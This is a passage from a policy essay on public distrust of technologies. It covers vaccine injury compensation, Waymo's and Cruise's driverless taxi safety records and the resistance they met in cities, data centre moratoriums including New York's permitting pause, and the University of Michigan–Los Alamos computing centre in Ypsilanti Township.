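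Congress responded in 1986 with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Someone who believes a covered vaccine has injured them files a claim against the government, and an official called a special master decides it. A table lists recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon after the injection they must begin. If the injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government can prove another cause. Otherwise, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. In either case, the claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

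The programme covers medical care and lost earnings, and pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually pays the claimant's lawyers too, even when a reasonable claim fails. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Injured people must go through the programme before they can sue the manufacturer, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design at all.

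Lawsuits over DTP fell sharply after the programme started in 1988. Manufacturers stayed in the business and developed a gentler whooping cough vaccine. But the programme attracted few new manufacturers, and the country ran short of several childhood vaccines in the early 2000s for other reasons.

The programme did not cover LYMErix because it included only vaccines that the government recommended for routine use in children. Doubts about the vaccine had contributed to its weak recommendation, which left the manufacturer exposed to ordinary lawsuits. A no-fault scheme for harm from AI or any other product could have the same gap if it covers only products that officials already trust.

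Including LYMErix in the federal vaccine injury compensation program would have reduced the manufacturer's legal risk, but it might not have restored demand. Whether the vaccine caused arthritis was disputed, so claimants would probably have had to prove that it did. Compensation also would not have satisfied people who wanted a warning on the label, and some might have seen the company's legal protection as another reason for distrust.

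The same gap could affect the Pfizer and Valneva vaccine. Its trial included children, so it could qualify, but only if the government recommends it for routine use. Advice on that normally comes from the committee that gave LYMErix its weak recommendation. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, replaced all 17 of the committee's members. In March 2026 a federal court ruled that he had appointed 13 of the new members unlawfully.

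Kennedy has also called the compensation programme broken and promised to change it. He can propose adding injuries to the table by regulation, which would make some claims easier to win and could help people whose injuries are real but hard to prove. But if he added injuries without good evidence that vaccines cause them, parents could reasonably take this as an official warning, and the programme could spread the kind of fear that ended sales of LYMErix.

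## Driverless taxis: safety records and city resistance

LYMErix left the market before there was enough data to settle the argument about its safety. Driverless taxis have a much longer record because some American cities have allowed them, though others have not. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was running them in ten cities by June 2026 (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do.

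New York and Massachusetts have still not legalised driverless taxis, partly because of distrust. One company, Cruise, gave people good reason for distrust in 2023, when it failed to tell regulators that one of its cars had dragged a woman along a street. But many of the strongest opponents are drivers who expect to lose their work, and better safety figures would not reassure them.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

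Waymo's own analysis covers the 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with a benchmark that estimates the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers divide the number of police-recorded crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas by the miles people drove there, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

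Injury crashes need another adjustment. Federal researchers estimate that Americans do not report about 32% of them to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to make up for this. The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo, a reduction of 82%. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be

3.77 × (1 − 0.32) = 2.56

and the reduction would be 74%.

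Waymo's cars compare best with the benchmark at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against a predicted 404. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against a predicted 93. The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against a predicted 169), partly because even a carefully driven car can be hit from behind.

For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the figures work out at three against 58. Chance could have changed a count this small considerably. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%.

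### An insurers' institute finds much the same

Waymo has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and released its data, but it has an obvious interest in the result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Because driverless car companies had to tell federal regulators about scrapes that ordinary drivers would ignore, the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

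| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The two analyses find about the same reduction, although their human rates differ by a factor of two and a half. Teoh and colleagues did not add unreported crashes to the human rate, and they covered whole urban areas, including quieter suburbs. They also left out some minor injuries in Waymo crashes that the company counts. Waymo's rate would still be 55% lower if its higher figure, 0.67, were compared with the lower human figure, 1.49, although that comparison would not be fair.

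The institute's study is not completely independent. Two of its authors had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for comparisons of this kind, and the study had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures because no national rule makes companies report mileage. Companies also write the crash descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used an AI model to classify descriptions from every driverless car company. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model, using the company's text, classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact records to study the more serious rear-end crashes, and found that driverless cars still struck another vehicle only about an eighth as often as another vehicle struck them.

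About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes the institute studied were empty, so they had no occupants who could be injured. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars do not explain why Waymo has fewer crashes. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% less common too.

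Some critics object to using human drivers as the standard, which Streetsblog USA (2026), a street safety publication, called "way too low". Teoh and colleagues accept that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that beating it does not make a car "safe". They also found large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% below it in San Francisco, and slightly above it in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on just two crashes. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether they are safer for cyclists than human drivers. Waymo's newer figures, from five times as many miles, show 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

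### Too few miles to compare deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. Teoh and colleagues' data make it possible to check this. Over about 222 billion miles, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage up to June would have produced

271.3 million × 2.2 ÷ 100 million = about 6 fatal crashes

Waymo's total mileage is growing quickly. Its figures through March 2026 add up to 220.6 million miles, and its cars drove about 51 million more in the next three months. At that pace, they would have reached about 356 million by the end of November, when the expected number of fatal crashes would be about eight. The table gives the chance of seeing so few fatal crashes if Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers.

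| Fatal crashes so far | Chance after 271 million miles | Chance after 356 million miles |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 or fewer | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 or fewer | 15% | 4.7% |

Researchers usually want this chance to be below 2.5% before they rule out luck. At least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, though other drivers seem to have caused both. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit a Waymo from behind and was then struck by another car. With two fatal crashes, the record up to June does not meet the 2.5% threshold, but the record up to November would meet it if there had been no more fatal crashes.

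The expected number of fatal crashes depends on the human rate used for comparison, which may be too high for the streets where Waymo drives. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and slower streets have fewer deaths. If people on Waymo's streets had fatal crashes at half the assumed rate, the expected number up to June would be three, and a company as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of having none. The miles driven by late 2026 are therefore too few for a reliable comparison of deaths.

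### What Cruise left out

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against a red light and drove off. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

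Cruise employees briefed the mayor's office, the federal road safety agency and California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. A law firm's report on those meetings, published by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, including some of the briefers. Those briefers planned to let a 45-second video of the dragging "speak for itself", and did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Journalists saw only a shorter version, which stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

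The law firm found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. It criticised their "us versus them" attitude to regulators but found no proof that they had meant to mislead anyone. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and its report covered almost none of Cruise's dealings with GM.

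Prosecutors took a harsher view. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written report to the federal agency that afternoon and did not correct this in another report ten days after the crash. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, separately fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

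The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, partly because it learned of the dragging from another agency rather than from Cruise. Cruise stopped all driverless service soon afterwards. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the taxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* described the market as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls". GM had already spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so it might have given up even without the scandal.

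Regulators had good reason to distrust Cruise, so the suspension is a poor example of excessive caution. Nobody can reliably estimate how many injuries Cruise's closure caused or prevented, because the company did not publish enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate.

### Whether the distrust spread to Waymo

Teoh and colleagues write that the Cruise collision and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian both reduced public confidence. National polls show little sign of such a drop after the Cruise collision. In the American Automobile Association's yearly survey, the share of drivers who said they were afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before the collision, then fell to 66% in early 2024 and 61% in 2025. The survey measures fear, which is not quite the same as distrust, and people in San Francisco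 may have reacted more strongly than the country as a whole.

After the collision, California suspended only Cruise. In August 2023, the state's utilities commission had let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite the city's objections. In March 2024, the commission allowed Waymo to expand into Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, again over local objections.

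Some people disabled or destroyed the cars. In the summer of 2023, before the Cruise collision, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd in the city's Chinatown smashed a Waymo and set it on fire in February 2024. In June 2025 people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, and Waymo suspended its service in part of the city. The cone protesters were objecting to driverless cars, but the cars in Los Angeles may simply have been convenient targets.

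### Cities and states that resist

New York State law still requires a human driver. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 (IT之家, *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望*, 2026). Popa attributes driverless taxis' absence from New York City to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Many of the city's drivers had borrowed heavily to buy taxi licences that lost most of their value after Uber arrived, so they had reason to doubt promises about new technology.

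Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York State officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*), but $12.7 million of that came from an Uber-backed group campaigning about insurance. In September, a new Waymo-backed group started promoting driverless cars as a road safety measure, and its supporters include a former state motor vehicles commissioner (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). His support may carry weight with legislators, but it could also confirm suspicions that regulators are too close to the companies.

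In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless taxi. Massachusetts's governor planned to legalise the taxis through an economic development bill, but dropped this in spring 2026 after labour leaders objected. The objectors included the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. In October, drivers' unions told a committee in neighbouring Cambridge that the cars threatened safety and the local economy, as Petersen (2026) reported in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*.

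Minneapolis considered a rule that would allow driverless taxis only if each one carried a paid human monitor. The council scheduled a final vote for 1 October 2026, and the mayor, who had criticised the rule, could veto it (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). In Illinois, a bill for a pilot programme had stalled by November while Waymo was mapping Chicago's streets, and drivers there also feared for their jobs (Shepherd, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*, 2026). Waymo announced in 2025 that it would open in Washington, D.C., the following year, but it first needed the city to pass rules for driverless cars.

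San Francisco cannot ban driverless taxis because California licenses them at state level. In July 2026 the city took its concerns to the federal government after traffic jams on Independence Day and breakdowns during power cuts, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Earlier, after Waymo's cars hit animals, city supervisor Jackie Fielder had asked the state to let residents vote on driverless cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

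### What a one-year delay might cost Boston

Suppose that Boston keeps Waymo out for a year, and that its taxis would have replaced trips by human drivers. The published rates give a rough estimate of the loss:

injury crashes avoided = miles × (human rate − Waymo's rate)

The table's mileage for Boston is a guess. It assumes that Waymo's cars would have driven as much there as they did in either Atlanta, one of its newer markets, or the San Francisco Bay Area. From March to June 2026, they drove 3.2 million miles in Atlanta and 15.3 million in the Bay Area.

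| Miles in a year | Rates | Injury crashes avoided |
|---|---|---:|
| 13.0 million, as in Atlanta | Teoh and colleagues | 16 |
| 13.0 million, as in Atlanta | Waymo | 40 |
| 61.4 million, as in San Francisco | Teoh and colleagues | 74 |
| 61.4 million, as in San Francisco | Waymo | 190 |

By Waymo's figures, about three of the 40 crashes and 12 of the 190 would have seriously injured or killed someone. The number of people hurt could be higher, because a single crash can injure several people.

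A new service takes time to reach this size. Waymo's cars drove only 140,000 driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2023, then five million in 2024. A one-year delay would therefore lead to very few extra crashes in the first year, but each later stage of growth would also come a year late. Over time, the total loss would approach a full year of driving at whatever size the service eventually reached.

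These rates may not hold in Boston. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. Waymo's estimate of the injury rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. With Atlanta's mileage, Waymo would avoid 18 crashes at Phoenix's rates and 78 at San Francisco's.

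The benefit also depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. A taxi that replaces a bus ride, or drives around empty between passengers, adds a car to the road. If only half of the taxis' miles replaced human driving, the estimate of 40 avoided crashes would fall to about 16. Waymo might also send the cars it had planned for Boston to another city. Boston's refusal would then mostly change where injuries were prevented, with a smaller effect on the national total.

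### Objections that better safety figures would not answer

A longer safety record could reassure people who are mainly afraid of crashes, but only if they believe it. Cruise made such records harder to believe by showing that a company might leave the worst part of an accident out of its account. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the government require every company to report its mileage by month and location, so that outsiders can calculate crash rates.

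Crash rates do not measure how often driverless taxis obstruct traffic. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may injure very few people and still block an ambulance. To assess complaints about obstructed streets, San Francisco would need records of how often the cars stall, for how long, and whether they get in the way of emergency crews. If Waymo fixed these problems and published the results, it could answer many of the city's complaints.

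Drivers who fear losing their jobs have little reason to care whether Waymo's cars have 60% or 90% fewer crashes. Better safety figures could even hurt them, since politicians would have one less reason to keep the cars out. Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, links the Minneapolis proposal to public worry about the technology. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, thinks the desire to protect jobs was a bigger reason than safety. The same seems true in Massachusetts, where the governor gave way to organised drivers. Injuries that result from these delays are therefore partly due to efforts to protect people's livelihoods, and not only to distrust.

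The Minneapolis rule would keep one paid job in each taxi, at or above the minimum wage. But Waymo would lose much of the saving from not paying a driver, and might decide not to start service there.

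## Data centre moratoriums and a university research computer

Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, comes mostly from their neighbours, whereas the strongest opponents of driverless taxis were often drivers who feared for their jobs. By October 2026, local governments in the United States had passed more than 300 moratoriums on building data centres, and New York had become the first state to pause some of the permits they need.

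A data centre moratorium aimed at AI companies could also hold back AI safety researchers, who need computers too. Nobody has documented a moratorium that delayed AI safety research. The closest case is a $1.25 billion computing centre that the University of Michigan plans to build in Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The township has tried to stop it but has so far failed.

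### 173 moratoriums in a month

Local governments passed eight data centre moratoriums in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026, according to a survey by Michael Bommarito that Davis and Olson (2026) charted in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*. On 18 July 2026, people held 142 protests against data centres in 42 states, according to Shah (2026), in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.*

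Data centre construction has continued anyway. Davis and Olson mapped 720 sites, 181 under construction and 539 planned. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the industry to add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and says that construction of nearly half of this is well advanced. It estimates that New York's pause has delayed nearly one gigawatt, or about 2% of what the country may add that year.

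Other figures make the opposition look more effective. Shah reports that in the first three months of 2026, developers delayed or cancelled 75 major projects worth more than $130 billion, partly because of organised local opposition. But this total doesn't separate projects that started a few months late from those that never started, and a developer who gives up on one county can apply in the next. Opposition is also rarely the only obstacle. Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico, has had problems with permits and its power supply as well as local opposition.

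Just before the November 2026 midterms, Davis and Olson called the elections an early test of whether voters would become a bigger obstacle to data centres. The Democrats won, and Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried the victory would slow construction. The result is weak evidence of what voters think about data centres, because they were also voting on many other issues, and politicians in both parties had already acted against the industry. These included New York's Democratic governor and the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, who ordered an audit in August that has added months of delay for data centres waiting to connect to the grid.

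### Bills, water and secret deals

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026, only a third of Americans approved of the pace of data centre construction, and 14% were comfortable with having one nearby. *'New York will lead the way'* (Sataua, 2026) mentions another poll in which Americans overwhelmingly said they would rather live near a nuclear power plant than a data centre. Nuclear power ranked highest for dread in Slovic's research, so this preference probably has little to do with the chance of a disaster. People may be thinking about noise, bills and how few permanent jobs a data centre offers.

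Some of the complaints are about measurable effects. Shah reports that a large data centre can use up to five million gallons of water a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people. Data centres used 4% of American electricity in 2024, and forecasters expect their demand to more than double by 2030. In many places, residents pay for part of the extra supply through their bills. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, officials blamed the construction of a Meta data centre for contaminating part of the town's recycled water system.

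Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water. A closed loop, which reuses the same water, saves most of it but can need much more energy, according to Scientific American. A town short of water might therefore prefer a closed loop, while a town with a weak grid might prefer evaporative cooling.

Other complaints are about honesty. The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) lists secret deals among the causes of the backlash, along with water and electricity costs, and describes campaigns to remove local officials from office. Shah describes a woman in Coweta County, Georgia, who learned from a news article that a developer wanted to build a 4.9-million-square-foot data centre behind her house. She did not know whom to ask, so she started a Facebook group, which more than 8,000 people have joined. The county board approved the project by three votes to two, citing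 its long-term financial benefits.

Some people oppose data centres because they dislike AI itself. In Frederick, Maryland, protesters demonstrated against artificial intelligence on the national day of data centre protests. A quieter data centre with its own power station would not address their objection.

One poll suggests that many opponents would accept data centres on better terms. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums softened when AI companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. This suggests that cost drives opposition more than hostility to AI does. But while pollsters can simply tell people that a company has made a commitment, a real company has to persuade them that it will keep it, which is harder if they first heard about the project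 from a newspaper.

### What New York paused

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. It directs the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, such as those for wetlands, air pollution and water. The order is narrower than the statewide moratorium on large data centres that news reports described.

The order covers centres that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts, so a developer cannot avoid it by installing half of the computers first and adding the rest later. According to *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026), by the law firm Phillips Lytle, the order also treats buildings on adjoining sites as one data centre, so splitting a large project among them does not exempt it.

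Much permitting can continue during the pause. The department still processes any application it had accepted as complete before 14 July. Local governments can still issue their own permits, and the pause covers only discretionary approvals, which officials can refuse on their own judgement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) concludes that a project needing only local permission might escape the pause entirely.

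The length of the pause is unclear. Hochul's press release limited it to one year, but the order itself sets no deadline. Under the order, the pause continues until another state agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a study of how data centres affect energy, water, air, noise and poorer communities. The agency has deadlines for related work on connecting data centres to the grid, with a conference due by the end of 2026 and a policy paper due by 12 February 2027.

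The order responds to the complaints about cost. It asks the agency to consider a fund through which data centres would pay for grid improvements, and it promises towns guidance on what to demand from developers. It does not give residents a right to know about a project earlier. In June, the state legislature had passed a stricter bill that would set the threshold for the pause at 20 megawatts and require public hearings on each project. In *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, Hodgson Russ expects Hochul to veto the bill.

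According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It specifically protects Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that gives New York universities shared AI computers. The legislature's bill has similar exemptions. New York's policymakers therefore considered the potential loss of research, which the Philippine court overlooked when it blocked laboratory work on GM crops along with commercial planting.

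The word "primarily" could still make the exemption too narrow or too broad. A commercial data centre that rents a tenth of its computers to universities is not primarily for research, so the exemption would not protect those users. Hodgson Russ also notes that the order defines research broadly. A company that trains new AI models could try to argue that its data centre is primarily for research, even though many residents want to stop this kind of centre.

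Exemptions can also decide whether a moratorium becomes law. Sataua reports that Maine's governor, Janet Mills, agreed with a moratorium but did not sign her legislature's bill, because it had no exemption for a $550 million data centre on the site of a closed paper mill.

### How the university lost the township

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos announced their plan in December 2024. Two months earlier, the university's governing board, the regents, had approved buying 20 acres on Textile Road in Ypsilanti Township. The site is near the Huron River and several miles from the main campus in Ann Arbor. The university says the main campus lacks the power lines and other infrastructure the computers need.

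At first the township objected mainly to the site. In August 2025 its board asked officials to support moving the project to an old General Motors factory site at Willow Run, also in the township, with more than 300 acres available. Ypsilanti Township objects in its *Information on Proposed Data Center* that the Textile Road plan would put an electrical substation 500 feet from a low- to moderate-income housing community. In February 2026 township leaders told the regents that they still preferred Willow Run.

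The following month, the university finished buying another 124 acres at Textile Road. The township's supervisor, Brenda Stumbo, learned of the purchase in a text message from the university on 18 March, according to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information*. On 31 March the township board voted to oppose a Los Alamos facility anywhere in the township. By August the township's attorney was telling Michigan Public (2026) that "we don't want them anywhere in this township."

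The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the purchase ended any chance of a compromise. Los Alamos officials had also spoken more openly about nuclear weapons at a meeting in January, which may have turned people against the project regardless of its location. The university kept studying Willow Run until July, then rejected it because the ground was contaminated, the property rights were complicated, and a project there could not get enough support from local government. If the township had trusted the university more, Willow Run might have had a better chance.

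The township had few ways to resist. A state university in Michigan does not have to follow local zoning rules and pays no local property tax, so the township board asked the local water utility for help. On 22 April 2026 the utility voted to stop providing or promising water and sewer connections to "data centers and AI computing facilities" for 12 months. In August the township also approved a moratorium on large utility structures.

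The water moratorium has probably not delayed the project. It will end in April 2027 unless the utility extends it, and the university does not plan to start construction until late that year or to open the centre until 2030. The university first planned to cool the computers by evaporating water, but by July it was considering a closed loop, which could almost eliminate the water needed for cooling and make the project less dependent on the utility. It says it is studying alternatives in response to residents' comments, so the opposition may have improved the design.

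### Representative Dingell's 21 questions

On 24 June, Debbie Dingell (2026), who represents the area in Congress, wrote to the university and Los Alamos about their "lack of transparency". She said she had been urging the university for more than two years to work openly with the township. She had asked for a public meeting where residents could question officials and hear the answers, but the university had instead held what she called a one-sided "open house". Her letter listed 21 questions about weapons, electricity, water, noise, emergency services and the choice of site.

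Domenico Grasso (2026), the university's president, answered all 21 on 10 July in a letter that the director of Los Alamos also signed. They said nobody would make or store nuclear weapons or materials at the centre, and the project would not raise local electricity rates because the university would pay for a new substation. They acknowledged that missing technical details had added to people's uncertainty, but said many of those details depended on the final site.

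The letter also corrected Dingell's statement that the project had a "designation" as a "Tier 1 High Value Target Risk", which sounds like an official warning that an enemy might attack it. Grasso pointed out that no state or federal agency had classified it that way. The phrase came from the township's resolution and letters from its attorney. Residents could still reasonably wonder whether a weapons laboratory's computer might be a target, but they had no official assessment that it was.

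The university held two town halls, on 9 September and 1 October, after it had chosen Textile Road. Residents could ask questions, but it was too late to influence the choice of site, the decision they cared about most. Paul Brown, one of the regents, called for a halt because the university had not involved local people enough. He told FOX 2 Detroit that a public body has "a responsibility to involve the people who live there."

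On 19 November the regents voted 7–1 to go ahead. They approved up to $785 million in construction costs (Allnutt, 2026, *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project*). The vote came with $5 million in commitments to community partnerships in Ypsilanti, or 0.4% of the project's $1.25 billion cost (Nissen, 2026, *U-M approves $1.25B supercomputing research center despite community pushback*). An electricians' union supported the centre for its construction jobs. The township said it would sue (Samilton, 2026, *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township*).

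### Is it a data centre?

The university says that the project is a research computing centre and "not a commercial data center". Joy Rohde, who teaches at the university, agrees in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (2026), although she is one of the project's critics. The centre's users would run scientific simulations, whereas a commercial data centre might stream films or run a chatbot for millions of people.

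For someone living nearby, the university's centre would differ less from a commercial one. It would start at about 50 megawatts and could grow to 100, and it would also need a substation, cooling equipment and backup generators. The University of Michigan says it would use less than a tenth of the energy of commercial data centres, but at 100 megawatts that would be true only in comparison with centres that use more than a gigawatt. Davis Wright Tremaine describes anything above 100 megawatts as typical of the largest class of data centre.

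The project's change of name has not helped the university win residents' trust. When the university announced the project in 2024, it called it an "AI research facility" (Gault, 2026, *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On*). It dropped that name as data centres for AI became unpopular. The change may have been innocent, but residents who already suspected the university of hiding something saw it as another attempt to do so. Even the electrician who spoke for the union at the regents' meeting joked about the name.

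### A weapons laboratory as the main user

The residents' best argument concerns who would use the computers. The university's own plans give 240,000 square feet to a federal facility, which would include classified research, and about 50,000 to an academic one:

240,000 ÷ (240,000 + 50,000) = 83% for Los Alamos

The share may be higher when measured by computing power. The World Socialist Web Site's *University of Michigan regents override community opposition* (2026) puts it at roughly 90%, and a student who spoke against the project at the regents' meeting gave the same figure. The site is a campaigning socialist publication that strongly opposes the centre, but its figure is not far from the university's own.

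Los Alamos has been fairly direct about its plans, and the university less so. At the open house in January, a reporter asked the laboratory's deputy director, Patrick Fitch, whether it would use its part of the centre for nuclear weapons research. "The short answer is yes," he said, according to The Michigan Daily's *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center to be used for nuclear weapons* (2026). Gault reports that the leaflets the university sent to residents stressed medical breakthroughs and cancer research. The university's website begins with medicine and mentions nuclear weapons later. In July, six months after Fitch's answer, Grasso's letter said only that the research "could also address" the laboratory's nuclear mission.

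This is a good reason for distrust. The university may not have said anything false, since its own scientists do want to study cancer and the weather. But a resident who read only the leaflet would have badly misunderstood what most of the building was for. The university can't offer much reassurance about the rest either, because Rohde reports that its officials admit they will probably not know what Los Alamos does there. By contrast, when the university ran a classified military laboratory at Willow Run during the Cold War, a committee of university officials with security clearances reviewed the laboratory's contracts.

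Part of the weapons work is also safety research. The United States no longer explodes nuclear weapons to test them, so Los Alamos uses computer simulations to check whether ageing warheads remain safe and reliable. News From The States reports that the country uses this kind of research to maintain about 3,700 weapons. Opponents of nuclear weapons might still prefer simulations to underground explosions. However, Rohde notes that the wider programme to modernise the arsenal includes designing new weapons, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the computing would go to each purpose.

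Blocking the centre in Ypsilanti would not necessarily stop either kind of work. Los Alamos is expanding its computing facilities in New Mexico, although Rohde says it is running out of space and water there. The university's scientists might lose more than Los Alamos, because they would have to find another partner or settle for a smaller computer.

The funding is also disputed. The university's website says that Los Alamos will contribute $300 million, but Grasso wrote to Dingell on 8 October that the laboratory "has made no commitment of funds," according to the World Socialist Web Site. The site also quotes the project's leader, Steven Ceccio, as saying that Los Alamos would not invest money at the start but would help to cover the cost, which the site expects it to do by paying rent. If so, the university and the state would bear the risk that their main tenant leaves or pays less than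 expected.

### How New York's rule would treat the Ypsilanti centre

If the project were in New York, the research exemption would probably decide whether the pause applied.

| Test in New York's order | The Ypsilanti project | Would the pause apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Can it use 50 megawatts or more? | About 50 at first, up to 100 later | Yes |
| Does it need a discretionary state environmental permit? | Michigan has to review its plans for stormwater and wetlands | Probably |
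| Was its application complete by 14 July 2026? | The university had not yet chosen a site | Yes, because it was not complete |
| Is it mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care? | Yes, though most of the research would be for Los Alamos | Probably not |

The project would probably be exempt, because the order seems to protect research in general, and simulating a warhead is research even if nobody can publish the results. A lawyer for the township could still argue that the exemption should cover only academic research, which would fill about a sixth of the building.

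New York's rule would therefore let the weapons laboratory's computer go ahead while pausing a commercial data centre of the same size next door, even though both would use similar amounts of electricity and make similar noise. The exemption protects useful research from a rule aimed at commercial data centres, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who object to the building itself or to this kind of research. 404 Media's *A Small Town Is Fighting a $1.2 Billion AI Datacenter* describes a resolution in which the council of the neighbouring city of Ypsilanti cites the centre's links to nuclear weapons as a reason to abandon it completely.

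Ypsilanti Township's main problem was that it had no power to refuse the university, whereas Finnish towns could refuse a nuclear waste repository. New York's order would also leave this problem unsolved, because it does not affect local permits and so gives towns no new power over a state university.

Ypsilanti is not a clear example of collateral loss either, because the opponents knew what the project was and many objected to its main purpose. They may also delay some medical or climate research, which would be a collateral loss. But by December 2026 they had not delayed the project's published schedule, and the university has not said that its work there would include AI safety.

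### Has any moratorium delayed AI safety research?

There is no documented case of a data centre moratorium delaying AI safety research or testing. None of the delayed projects that Davis and Olson describe in New Mexico, Texas and New York is a research centre. A convincing case would need a safety project with funding and a plan, and evidence that it lost access to computers because of a moratorium.

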